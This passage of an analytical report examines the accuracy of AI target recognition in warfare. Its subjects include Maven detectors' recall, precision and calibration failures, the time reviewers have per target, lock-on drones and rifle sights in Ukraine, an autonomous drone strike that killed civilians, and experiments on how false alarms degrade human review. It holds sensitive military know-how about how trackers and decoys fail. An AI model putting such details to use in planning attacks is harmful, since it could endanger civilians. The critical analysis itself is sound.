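If the figure is recall, the detector could make an analyst much worse or noticeably better at finding tanks, depending on how the analyst uses it. An analyst who looks only at the software's marks can find at most 60% of the tanks, and at most 30% in snow, although the same person searching unaided would find 84%. An analyst who searches the whole image and then checks the marks could find about 94% (1 − 0.16 × 0.40), if the person and the software miss tanks independently of each other.

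If the figure is precision, 40 of every 100 objects marked as tanks are not tanks, and in snow the number rises to 70. An operator who accepted every mark would approve many attacks on the wrong objects.

Neither summary gives the number of images in the test, whether the people and the software saw the same ones, how long the people had, or what threshold the software used. The summaries also give no human score for snow, so it is unclear whether snow widened the gap between people and software or made the task harder for both.

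Manson told The Wire China that Maven's staff struggled to test their algorithms partly because they had no baseline for human performance. They also thought it unfair to compare the software with analysts, since it could search far more ground than any analyst and leave people to check what it found. The objection is reasonable, because a detector with 60% recall over a whole province may find more tanks than an analyst with 84% recall over one valley. But false positives also increase with the area searched, so the people checking the results have to be able to catch them.

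*Point, click, destroy* reports that, long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. This figure is less famous but more useful for assessing wrongful engagements. At that rate, an area 10 kilometres by 10 would have 1,000 incorrect detections. If it also contained 20 real tanks and the detector found every one, about 2% of the detections would be correct. One person spending a minute on each would need 17 hours to check them all. The review does not specify how long after deployment this was, or how many of these detections reached an operator's screen after other filters. The number of locations passed to Ukraine suggests that people or software discarded nearly all of them.

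These figures are historical, and the developers have since retrained the detectors. A web search found no accuracy figure for Maven from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the corps developed the Smart System, leaves out some details and says publishing them would be inappropriate while the system is in operational use.

Officials have been more willing to publish figures for speed than for accuracy. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025), speaking as director of NGA, discussed the need for a "report card". He said that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then named the models' speed as the best measure of a year's progress, saying their time lag had improved by 80%. He gave the same measure in an interview with The Cipher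 Brief. Faster detection helps against moving targets, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell combatants from non-combatants.

Whitworth did explain in the interview why the task is hard. At an airport passport gate, he said, a face fills about 80% of the camera's view, whereas an object of interest in a satellite picture fills about 0.02%. In an image 1,000 pixels square, that is 200 pixels, or a patch about 14 pixels across. This is well within the range of sizes that the detectors in the TNO trial handled badly.

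### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

In May 2026, GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* reported Manson's account that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models to it, and 5,000 afterwards. Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, work mainly with text. Manson said they speed up the steps that lead to a decision and do not find the targets by computer vision. The increase therefore means that the detectors' output, right or wrong, can move through the later steps faster, and is not evidence that the detectors became more accurate.

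The figure of 5,000 targets a day also describes capacity rather than actual attacks. *Point, click, destroy* attributes it to an NGA official and describes it as the ability to "identify and hit" that many targets. According to totals Manson quoted, US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran and up to about 6,000 in the first ten days, an average of up to about 600 a day. She told Hendrix that Maven was in use in the campaign, but that the high numbers were not necessarily due to AI.

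Whitworth said that a team of 20 using Maven had matched or exceeded the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. To estimate how long a person could spend on each target at the rates above, suppose that such a team works two 12-hour shifts with ten people on each, that they only review targets, and that one person looks at each target once.

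| People reviewing at any time | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (for example, a commander who approves everything) | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 (a team of 20 in two shifts) | 14 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 50 (a team of 100 in two shifts) | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |

These times are overestimates, because real staff also talk to pilots, write reports and answer the telephone. The times also hold only if every mark reviewed becomes a target. If reviewers reject half of the marks, they must review 10,000 a day to produce 5,000 targets, which cuts the time for each mark from 2.9 minutes to 86 seconds. To keep the 14 minutes it had at the lower volume, the military would need five times as many reviewers.

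Three minutes is probably long enough to check that a bounding box is on a tank in a clear picture, but it is not long enough to watch a house and find out who lives there. If one officer has to approve everything, that officer has 17 seconds for each approval, slightly less than the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reported spending on each person listed by Lavender.

Army leaders want to go faster still. Whitworth described a goal for units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If all 20 members of the team worked at once, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. He also mentioned millions of detections a day across NGA. With ten people on duty at all times, even a million detections a day would get less than a second each, so software or a rule of thumb must discard nearly all of them before anyone looks.

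Some of the time Maven saves comes from clerical work rather than from checking targets. Staff in older targeting cells spent many hours copying coordinates between systems by hand, which did not make anyone safer. If Maven sped up only this work, reviewers could have more time for each target than before, provided commanders used the saved time for more careful checks rather than for more targets.

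Manson's account of one army artillery targeter suggests the second. He was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up on the screen, with little indication of why the software had marked them. This may be automation bias, but the account does not include how many of the marks were right, whether he was in an exercise or a war, or what checks came before and after his click. If earlier filters had left him with marks that were 99% right, accepting nearly all of them would be sensible. But he would probably have clicked the same way if only 60% had been right, and he had no quick way to tell the difference.

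### The Air Force missile detector

In a test that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described in December 2021, the confidence score would have given an operator false reassurance instead of a warning. Simpson was then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) relayed the report.

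The software was an experimental target recogniser that had not been fielded. Its developers first gave it sensor data on one surface-to-surface missile, viewed obliquely (from the side and above), and it performed well. They then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the software was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its stated confidence was 90%.

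The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so the drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to the angle alone. Simpson's figures were also approximate, and Defense One does not report how many images the test used, what counted as correct, or whether 90% was the average score or the score of a typical detection. None of this makes much difference to the main result, because the gap between 25% and 90% is too large for rounding to plausibly explain.

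Engineers call this kind of change distribution shift, meaning that the images a detector receives in use differ from those it learned from. A neural network learns whatever patterns separate missiles from other things in its training pictures. If all of those pictures show a missile from the side, the patterns may include the wheels of its launcher and the shape of its shadow. From overhead, the wheels are hidden and the missile looks like a thin rectangle, similar to a pipe or a lorry trailer. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator quoted by Defense One, calls software that fails this way "brittle".

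The score stays high because of how the network computes it. In one common design, the last layer produces a raw number z for each class it knows and converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score for class i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j

If the raw numbers are 4 for "missile", 1 for "truck" and 1 for "background", the score for "missile" is 0.91. This means only that "missile" fits the picture much better than the other two classes, not that it fits well. A class that the developers left out, such as "pipe", cannot receive any of the score.

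### Calibration

Testers check a detector's calibration by sorting its marks into groups by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its marks that were right. The two match in a well-calibrated detector. The first three rows of the table below are invented groups of 600, 300 and 100 marks, chosen so that the totals match Simpson's figures. The last row shows results from the real test.

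| Stated confidence | Actually right, familiar images | Actually right, new images |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (invented) | 95% | 28% |
| 85% (invented) | 84% | 22% |
| 75% (invented) | 78% | 16% |
| About 90% (the Air Force test) | No figure given | About 25% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged over all the marks:

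ECE = sum over groups of (marks in group ÷ all marks) × |share right − average confidence|

For the invented detector, this is 0.6 percentage points on the familiar images and 65 points on the new ones. A report that gave only the first number would be accurate but would mislead anyone who used the detector in the new conditions.

Raising the threshold hardly helps in the new images, because wrong marks are only slightly more likely than correct ones to score low. If the operator hides every mark that scores below 0.9, leaving only those in the top row, the share that are correct rises from 25% to 28%.

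Calibration can also fail when every object looks exactly as it did in training and only the base rate has changed. Suppose half the objects in the test pictures were targets, and a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1. Where one object in 100 is a target, dividing those odds by 99 gives 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. The display would still show 0.9 unless somebody had corrected for the change.

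### Terrain, snow, viewing angle and disguise

Maven's detectors have also lost accuracy in the field. The programme trained many of them on video from the Middle East and Afghanistan, because American drones were flying there. The public figures are rough, and none comes with a full description of the test, but the drops in accuracy are large.

| Change in conditions | Before | After | Account |
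|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan to the Philippines | 70% | 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ordinary conditions to snow | About 60% | 30% | Nordot |
| Earlier theatres to Ukraine, before retraining | No figure given | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Oblique to near-overhead view, with a new sensor | "Performed well" | About 25% | Defense One |

In the Philippines, the objects were different and the background was mostly green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the detectors could not recognise tanks at first, or anything in snow. They also could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so they could not be used to assess damage after an attack. A detector that marks wrecks as working tanks will also lead crews to attack them again, and people may be sheltering in them or stripping them for parts.

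Maven's developers began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a detector that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that its accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", and that spray on the lens of a drone boat with one camera could interrupt tracking. A boat with several cameras would be less vulnerable. She also heard the argument that errors matter less at sea, because a weapon that misses a ship hits water, while one that misses in a city hits civilians. That argument holds for weapons that miss, but it is much weaker when a detector mistakes a ferry for a destroyer.

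None of these figures isolates the effect of camouflage or decoys. An enemy chooses these, unlike snow, and can change them after learning what the detector fails to recognise. Camouflage mainly causes misses. The 2026 study of camouflaged vehicles mentioned earlier combined several kinds of camera because paint that matches leaves in visible light may stand out in infrared.

Decoys such as inflatable tanks are designed to look like real targets, so they cause false positives, and good decoys cause false positives with high confidence scores. If 30% of the tank-shaped objects in an area are decoys that look perfect from above, any score above 0.7 from a detector using only overhead images would be too high, however well the detector has been trained. Attacking a decoy wastes a missile and reveals the launcher's position, and if the enemy has parked the decoy beside a house, the attack may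 also kill the people inside.

### What recalibration, rejection and retraining can repair

Recalibration leaves the detector alone and corrects its scores. Testers collect marks from the new conditions, establish which were right, and fit a formula that turns the old score into a more honest one. A common formula works on the log-odds of the score p, which are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

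A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, and a score of 0.25 has log-odds of −1.10. Setting a = 1 and b = −3.30 therefore lowers the score of marks from 0.9 to 0.25. A simpler method fixes b at zero and only shrinks the log-odds. It could not correct a two-way "missile or not" score of 0.9 to 0.25, because shrinking positive log-odds never lowers the score below 0.5.

The corrected score helps operators judge how likely a mark is to be wrong, but recalibration does not remove false marks or find missed missiles. If a is positive, the marks also stay in the same order, so the ROC curve does not change. With the threshold at 0.5, a display full of marks at 0.25 would go blank. That is better than a display full of false marks with high scores, but the operator would then have to search unaided.

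The correction also requires somebody to check which marks were right in the new place. A small sample is enough to reveal a large error. If a team checks 20 marks and only five are right, a claim of 90% is clearly too high, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. With 100 marks and 25 right, the range narrows to roughly 17% to 35%. In a war, even 20 reliable answers may be hard to get, since checking a suspected missile launcher can mean sending an aircraft or a person to look at it. The correction also has to be redone when conditions change again, since one fitted in January snow may be wrong by April.

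Another approach is to reject unfamiliar images. The software stores a summary of the features the network computed from its training images, measures how far each new image's features are from them, and withholds the mark or adds a warning if the distance is too great. In principle, this suits the Air Force case well, because a check that flagged the overhead view as new could have replaced "missile, 0.9" with "unfamiliar image".

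A check that rejects marks because they are unfamiliar can also reject correct ones. Suppose a detector in new terrain makes 1,000 marks, of which 250 are right, and the check rejects 90% of them regardless of whether they are right. This cuts the wrong marks from 750 to 75, which is a real gain, but it also cuts the right ones from 250 to 25. The share that are right is still 25%. A commander who needs to find missile launchers that day may well order the check switched off.

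Rejecting unfamiliar images also doesn't prevent errors on objects that resemble the training pictures, such as a good decoy or a civilian truck of the same model the army uses. Both will pass the check with high scores.

Retraining on pictures from the new conditions can improve the detector. In 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps gathered more satellite images of Ukraine, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms overnight. Scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% began to recover. Kraus writes that by May, about three months after the invasion, the corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians. Three months is quick for a military programme, but Manson points out that an army may want the speed of AI most in the opening days of a war, when its detectors have had the least training on the terrain and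 the enemy's equipment.

The pictures needed to train a detector may not exist. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Defense One notes that Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians or streetlights. Developers can generate artificial pictures from real ones, but these vary only in ways the developers thought of. Labelling has also been a problem. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes so bored that they wrote expletives on the images. NGA has since put out a contract worth about $700 million for labelling alone.

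In The Cipher Brief interview, Whitworth's preferred safeguard was to have several sources point to the same identification. A radio intercept does not depend on snow or viewing angle, so it can expose an error that a second detector trained on the same pictures would repeat. But it helps only if it is separate evidence. It adds very little if the analyst looks for intercepts because the display has marked a tank, then reads an ambiguous one as coming from a tank crew.

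## Rifle sights and drones that lock onto a target chosen by a person

In some weapons now in use, a person picks the target, and software then follows it and helps the weapon hit it, which engineers call locking on. Maven uses the opposite order, in which detectors propose targets and people then check them.

The software follows one object that a person has already chosen, so how common targets are in the surrounding area matters less than it does for Maven. Wrongful engagements depend more on what the person chose, whether the software keeps following the same object, and what changes between the choice and the impact.

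### The SMASH rifle sight

Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, makes a computerised rifle sight called SMASH. The current model weighs 740 grams. The sales brochure *SMASH 3000* (Smart Shooter, 2026) lists four steps for using the sight: aim, suggest, lock and fire.

The shooter points the rifle towards a possible target, and the software searches the view through the sight and draws a box around any object it detects. According to Wasserbly (2023), writing for the defence publisher Janes, the shooter then uses a switch on the forestock, the part of the rifle under the barrel, to select the target and lock onto it. The software then tracks the object.

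It also works out where the rifle has to point, because a bullet takes time to arrive and falls on the way. For a target moving across the line of fire, the basic sum is:

Lead = crossing speed × flight time of the bullet

A bullet that averages 800 metres a second covers 200 metres in a quarter of a second. In that time, a man walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 38 centimetres, and the bullet drops about 31 centimetres. A small drone crossing at 15 metres a second, 100 metres away, moves 1.9 metres before the bullet arrives, so a shot aimed straight at it would pass well behind it. Flight time and drop depend on the ammunition, so the shooter can choose between ballistic settings.

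The shooter then squeezes the trigger and holds it. Defense Review's *Smart Shooter SMASH Family of Fire Control Systems* explains that the system delays the shot until the gun is pointing correctly, then releases it. In the version that Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2024) describes, a blocking mechanism in a replacement grip controls the release.

SMASH fires only when a person has locked on and is holding the trigger, and the rifle is lined up with whatever the software is tracking. Neither condition depends on whether the target is lawful. Unlike a device that only follows a chosen target, SMASH also draws the first box, so a shooter may lock onto a man mainly because a box appeared around him. A Maven operator risks the same over-trust, but usually has more time to think.

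The US Army is one buyer of the sights, which it wanted for shooting down small drones. The main identification problem in that job is telling enemy drones from friendly ones. Janes (2022) quotes the company as saying that the Pentagon's office for countering small drones selected SMASH in June 2020, and that the Army then decided to buy a lighter model, the SMASH 2000L. Wasserbly reports a further Army contract in October 2023.

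There is little public evidence of how well the sight works. Soldier Systems Daily's *SIG Range Day 20* reports that moving targets were easy to hit out to 200 metres, and Defence Blog reports that an Air Force colonel tried the sight at Beale Air Force Base. Both were demonstrations. A proper test would have the same people shoot at the same targets with and without the sight, and would include some targets they should not shoot. The maker's brochures gave the range against small drones as 200 metres in 2024 and 100 metres in 2026, while the range against ground targets stayed at 300 metres.

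Defence Blog adds that the device helps limit friendly fire, because the weapon cannot fire unless the shooter has deliberately locked on. This could prevent some hasty or stray shots, but it would not stop a shooter who mistakes a comrade for an enemy and locks onto him.

### How a drone follows a locked target

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use attack drones that can lock onto a target. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching its camera feed through goggles. Jamming often cuts the radio link during the approach, and hills can also block it. If the pilot chooses a target and locks onto it while the link still works, the drone can finish the approach on its own.

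The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other manufacturers' drones. The test pilot, Janusz, placed a square cursor over a black SUV, and a window showed a stabilized close-up of it. When he selected "pixel lock", crosshairs settled on the middle of the vehicle and he took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the moving car from about 65 metres up, and he took back control just before impact. They continued for another half-hour, and the driver never evaded the drone.

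The software has to follow the target and fly the drone at the same time. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, that uses a separate algorithm for each job. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the picture changes.

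The New York Times watched an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka, where jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. Surveillance drone footage had shown signs that a Russian drone team had moved into some abandoned warehouses. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator compared their camera picture with a map, agreed on a building, and released a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The link failed during the dive, but the drone still hit the building. It was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

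Drones that lock onto a target have spread quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, and cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw". By the end of that year, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 lock-on modules, although drones under full human control were still far more common. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that AI guidance for the final approach spread widely to FPV drones from 2025. Fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys far behind the front, followed in 2026.

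### Reported hit rates

Most published hit rates come from people who make, use or promote these drones. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, officials and companies. The Christian Science Monitor carried a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official gave figures in 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports a claim by developers, and DroneXL (2026) repeats one from a Bumblebee sales pamphlet.

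| Who gives the figure | Pilot steers to the end | Software completes the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Military and company interviewees (CSIS) | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Ukrainian official (The Christian Science Monitor) | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |
| Developers (Euromaidan Press) | No figure given | 80% |
| Sales pamphlet (DroneXL) | No figure given | Over 70% |

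These figures are estimates, a forecast and sales claims, not results from a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without a lock. The gain also depends on how skilled the unaided pilot is. CSIS says guidance makes a strike three or four times more likely to succeed, but the same study puts highly skilled pilots' success rate without guidance at 30–50%. For them, the gain would be closer to a doubling. The commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, who goes by "Michael", told Forbes that a skilled pilot with good equipment could reach 80% unaided. His own tests of the software were inconclusive.

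The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Forbes reported that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they could reach a target. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 50 before the pilots can lock onto anything, and hits targets with 40 of the remaining 50. The developer can claim a hit rate of 80%, although only 40% of the drones launched hit a target.

A large improvement is still plausible, because the jammers that protect many targets can't stop a drone that no longer needs its radio link in the last stretch of its flight.

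### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit means that the drone reached the object the pilot chose, even if the pilot chose the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots make 100 attacks and in 10 of them mistake a civilian van for a military one. At a hit rate of 15%, they hit 15 vehicles on average, including 1.5 civilian vans. At 75%, they hit 75, including 7.5 civilian vans. The higher hit rate means that they hit five times as many civilian vans, although these still make up 10% of all hits.

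A lock can also make attacks safer for bystanders. CSIS reports that units often need only one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. If pilots attack every chosen vehicle until they hit it, they will destroy the same 10 civilian vans with or without the lock, but fewer drones will miss and explode elsewhere if they use it.

To measure identification, someone would have to establish what each locked object was and report what share were lawful targets. Published figures for these devices mostly describe how well they reach the target. The terms used can hide this difference. CSIS gives a module called ZIR a "precision of roughly 90 cm", which is a distance from the aim point and unrelated to a detector's precision. DroneXL's headline called the pamphlet's direct-hit rate a "kill rate", although a drone can hit a warehouse without killing anyone, or kill a civilian.

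### How locks go wrong, and who can still stop the attack

Pilots often have to choose targets using poor images. CSIS notes that analogue video remains common on FPV drones because it is cheap and reliable, despite its low resolution. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex told Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder about a guided strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. If a pilot mistakes a tractor for a tank, the software will follow the tractor just as well.

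A pilot who realises the mistake can still stop the attack if the drone has an override, but only while the link is working. Janusz repeatedly overrode Underdog. For VGI-9, another widely used system, CSIS mentions only a limited ability to adjust the drone's path after the lock while the link lasts.

Longer lock ranges make it harder for the pilot to identify the target. Underdog's range grew from 400 metres to 2,000. At five times the distance, a vehicle covers one twenty-fifth as many pixels in the same camera, and enlarging the picture does not restore the missing detail. The Institute for the Study of War cites a manufacturer who said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A pilot who locks on from 2,000 metres needs a much better camera or has to rely on what another drone has already seen. The drone also flies for longer after the lock, up to 100 seconds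 instead of 20 at a speed of 20 metres a second, which gives the pilot more time to notice a mistake but also more time in which the link could fail.

Sometimes the pilot chooses the right target but the software starts to follow something else. A tracker searches each new frame for whatever best matches the target, so it can switch if two similar vehicles pass close together or the target disappears behind a tree. The institute describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Michael found that the lock worked only if the target stood out clearly from its background. The New York Times points out that NORDA's test used a lone car in daylight, with no traffic or parked vehicles that the software could mistake for the target. Supply roads far behind the front may have many of both.

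Some systems move the aim point by design. Mex said that his had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he set the aim point while still two or three kilometres from a car, the system would shift it onto the car. This is useful when the car is the target, but if he set the aim point between an army lorry and a civilian car, the correction could take the drone to either.

The pilot may see the crosshairs move and take back control, but often has very little time. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. At 20 metres a second, a picture taken 100 metres from the target reaches the pilot when the drone has 40 to 60 metres left to fly. The pilot could not stop a swerve in the last second even with a working link.

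A rifle sight has no radio link to lose, but if its lock jumped to the wrong person, the shot could be just as hard to stop. Smart Shooter's *Special Forces* (2025) advertises SMASH for shooting at someone who is hiding behind a hostage. If the lock slipped to the hostage, the sight would release the shot when the rifle lined up with them. The shooter would already be holding the trigger, without knowing exactly when the rifle would fire. To prevent the shot, he would have to notice the change and let go within a fraction of a second. No public account cited here describes such a slip, but a test of the sight for this use should look for one.

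A lock that was right when the pilot made it can also be wrong by the time the drone arrives. According to United24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, Ukrainian drones can lock onto vehicles or personnel in the last several hundred metres of flight. At 20 metres a second, 300 metres takes 15 seconds, long enough for a soldier to see the drone, drop his rifle and raise his hands. A tracker that only matches his appearance will keep following him. If the target is a lorry, the tracker may not detect a child who walks up to it.

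In both cases, a pilot who is still watching can break off the attack if the system allows it, but nobody can if the link has failed. An artillery crew can't call back a shell either, so the lock doesn't create a wholly new danger. But an FPV pilot who steers to the end can change his mind until the last moments, and he loses that chance when the link fails, which is when a lock is most useful.

### Drones that choose for themselves

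Other drones also search for targets. The Bumblebee pamphlet says that the software highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before the pilot spots them, but according to DroneXL, the drone's engineers told the Ukrainians that a person must designate the target. This is aided target recognition followed by a lock, so an attack can go wrong if the pilot accepts a false mark or if the lock is bad.

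ZIR detects targets and locks onto them automatically from a kilometre away. CSIS lists "civilian automobiles" among the target types it can identify. It is unclear from the list how units use that class. They might use it to avoid civilian cars or to find soldiers driving them.

When a drone attacks without human review, nobody rejects its false positives. With the detector and base rate from the earlier invented example, about 69 of every 100 drones that attacked the first thing they marked would attack something that was not a target. Commanders can lower that number by sending the drones only to places where nearly everything is military. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons, particularly if false positives could lead to friendly fire.

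Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike. The practical meaning of this requirement depends on when the person decides. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the defence ministry describes long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment from live video. If the link has been lost by then, the person has chosen only where to send the drone, and the software chooses the object to strike. The Ukrainian company X-Drone has developed quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person involved. Pilots can abort an attack that the software has selected, but if communications fail, the drones could find and attack targets on their own. At the end of 2025, it was not clear whether this had happened.

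In May 2025, the Institute for the Study of War relayed an account of Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six, reportedly selected their own targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was said to be launching 30 to 50 of them a day. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a self-targeting model, the V2U, in October 2025, and that another, the Geran-4, appeared in 2026. Much of the public information about these drones comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, often after examining wreckage, which can show what a drone was equipped to do more easily than what it did on a particular flight.

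The most detailed case is an attack on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation from that August. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna for remote control. The computer held unencrypted terrain pictures and code listing the kinds of object the system was trained to attack. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*, a Bulgarian summary of the same investigation, adds that Ukrainian authorities believe Russia had been testing such drones in the area since May.

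The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, and the code supports the claim that software chose the object. But both findings come from the Ukrainian side. Nvidia, working from photographs, confirmed only that the computer was one of its models.

It is less clear how much the software chose. The Insider says operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, whereas International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says they sent it to the general area. In The Insider's account, people had already chosen a petrol station in a city, and the software decided only which part of it to hit.

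Investigators think the drone was aiming for propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them. If the investigators are right, the detector may have identified the tanks correctly, which an accuracy test would have counted as a success. If the drone had flown better, the attack could have been worse, because an explosion at the tanks would have endangered people near the station.

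## Experiments with soldiers and imperfect target marking

When a person has to approve each attack, the number of wrongful attacks depends on how many of the false marks that person accepts. This is almost impossible to measure in combat, because nobody finds out what every marked object really was, so researchers show people simulated scenes in which some marks are deliberately wrong. Much of the published work comes from the US Army's night-vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and from researchers in Canada.

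### Icons over tanks and houses

In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018), Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues had 140 people look for tanks in computer-generated grassland. The task needed no military training, so the team used 83 students and 57 online workers, who earned $3 each. Participants clicked on every tank they could see, with no time limit, in 54 scenes where small tank icons marked possible targets. They also searched nine scenes without icons as a baseline for each person.

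The team randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups. One group saw icons prone to false alarms, which marked every tank but also some houses. The other group saw icons prone to misses, which marked only tanks but missed some of them. The reliability of the icons changed every nine scenes, and the participants knew that some of the systems helping them would be better than others.

| Stated reliability | False-alarm group | Miss group |
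|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 tanks with icons, 27 houses with icons | 9 tanks with icons, 27 without |
| 55% | 20 tanks with icons, 16 houses with icons | 20 tanks with icons, 16 without |
| 85% | 30 tanks with icons, 6 houses with icons | 30 tanks with icons, 6 without |
| 100% | 36 tanks with icons | 36 tanks with icons |

"Reliability" therefore means precision in the first group, where recall was always 100%, and recall in the second, where precision was always 100%.

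The targets the system missed did not measurably reduce participants' accuracy. Even when three quarters of the tanks had no icon, participants did not miss more of them than they had unaided. They compensated by searching for longer, which they reported took more mental energy. A tank without an icon looks the same as it would with no aid, so a detector that misses targets leaves the searcher no worse off as long as he keeps searching. Monfort and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a system that missed as many as 70% of the targets still improved people's performance.

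Even a fairly small share of false alarms, houses wrongly marked as tanks, made people miss more tanks than they had with no aid. Compared with the miss group, people in the false-alarm group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on something that was not one. They spent less time on each scene as the false alarms increased. Yet every tank in their scenes had an icon over it, so they could have found them all by clicking on every icon.

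As reliability fell, these participants accepted more of the wrong icons and fewer of the right ones, so they had become worse at telling tanks from houses. Neither over-trust nor distrust alone explains this, because over-trust would make people accept more icons of both kinds and distrust would make them accept fewer. The team's explanation is that the clutter overwhelmed the participants and they gave up looking carefully.

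The design of the experiment may account for part of the difference. At 25% reliability, the false-alarm group had nine tanks to find and the miss group had 36. Fewer tanks take fewer clicks, so a shorter search doesn't prove less effort. People also tend to overlook rare targets more often than common ones. But the different numbers of tanks do not easily explain why the participants accepted a larger share of the wrong icons.

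If real operators behave this way, the formula underestimates wrongful approvals when it keeps the acceptance rate fixed. Suppose an army lowers its detector's confidence threshold, doubling the false positives, and the extra clutter raises the share of them that operators accept from 10% to 15%. Wrongful approvals would then triple, but the formula with a fixed rate would show them only doubling.

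The participants seem not to have noticed the effect. Both groups reported similar trust in the icons and a similar workload at each level of reliability, and neither trusted the icons more than themselves. This matters because some sensors under development will let soldiers set the detector's sensitivity. A soldier will probably worry more about an overlooked tank than an extra icon, and so turn the sensitivity up. The detector will then miss fewer tanks, but the soldier and detector together may miss more, and the soldier may not realize it because he trusts the icons as much as before.

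Monfort and colleagues accept that soldiers in danger would try harder than students working for course credit, but point out that military watches are long and that even motivated people can't pay close attention indefinitely. They also cite experiments that found different results. In two of them, false alarms and misses did similar damage, and in another, people trusted a system prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses.

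### Labels on distant vehicles

In *Simulating human vehicle identification performance with infrared imagery and augmented reality assistance* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019), twenty soldiers identified vehicles in infrared images, a harder task than finding them. They were given labels that were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. The imperfect labels clearly helped only at the longest range.

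The likely reason is that labels help when they are right more often than the soldier would be alone. Suppose a soldier can correctly name 95% of vehicles at short range, 70% at medium range and 30% at long range. If he copied labels that were 75% right, he would do much worse at short range, slightly better at medium range and far better at long range. He could beat both his own score and the labels' by rejecting labels that look wrong, but only if he could see the vehicles clearly. The labels therefore help him most at long range, where he is least able to catch their errors.

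According to Monfort and colleagues, a 2001 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues found that an unreliable aid affected performance only when the task was difficult. People did well on easy tasks however unreliable the aid was.

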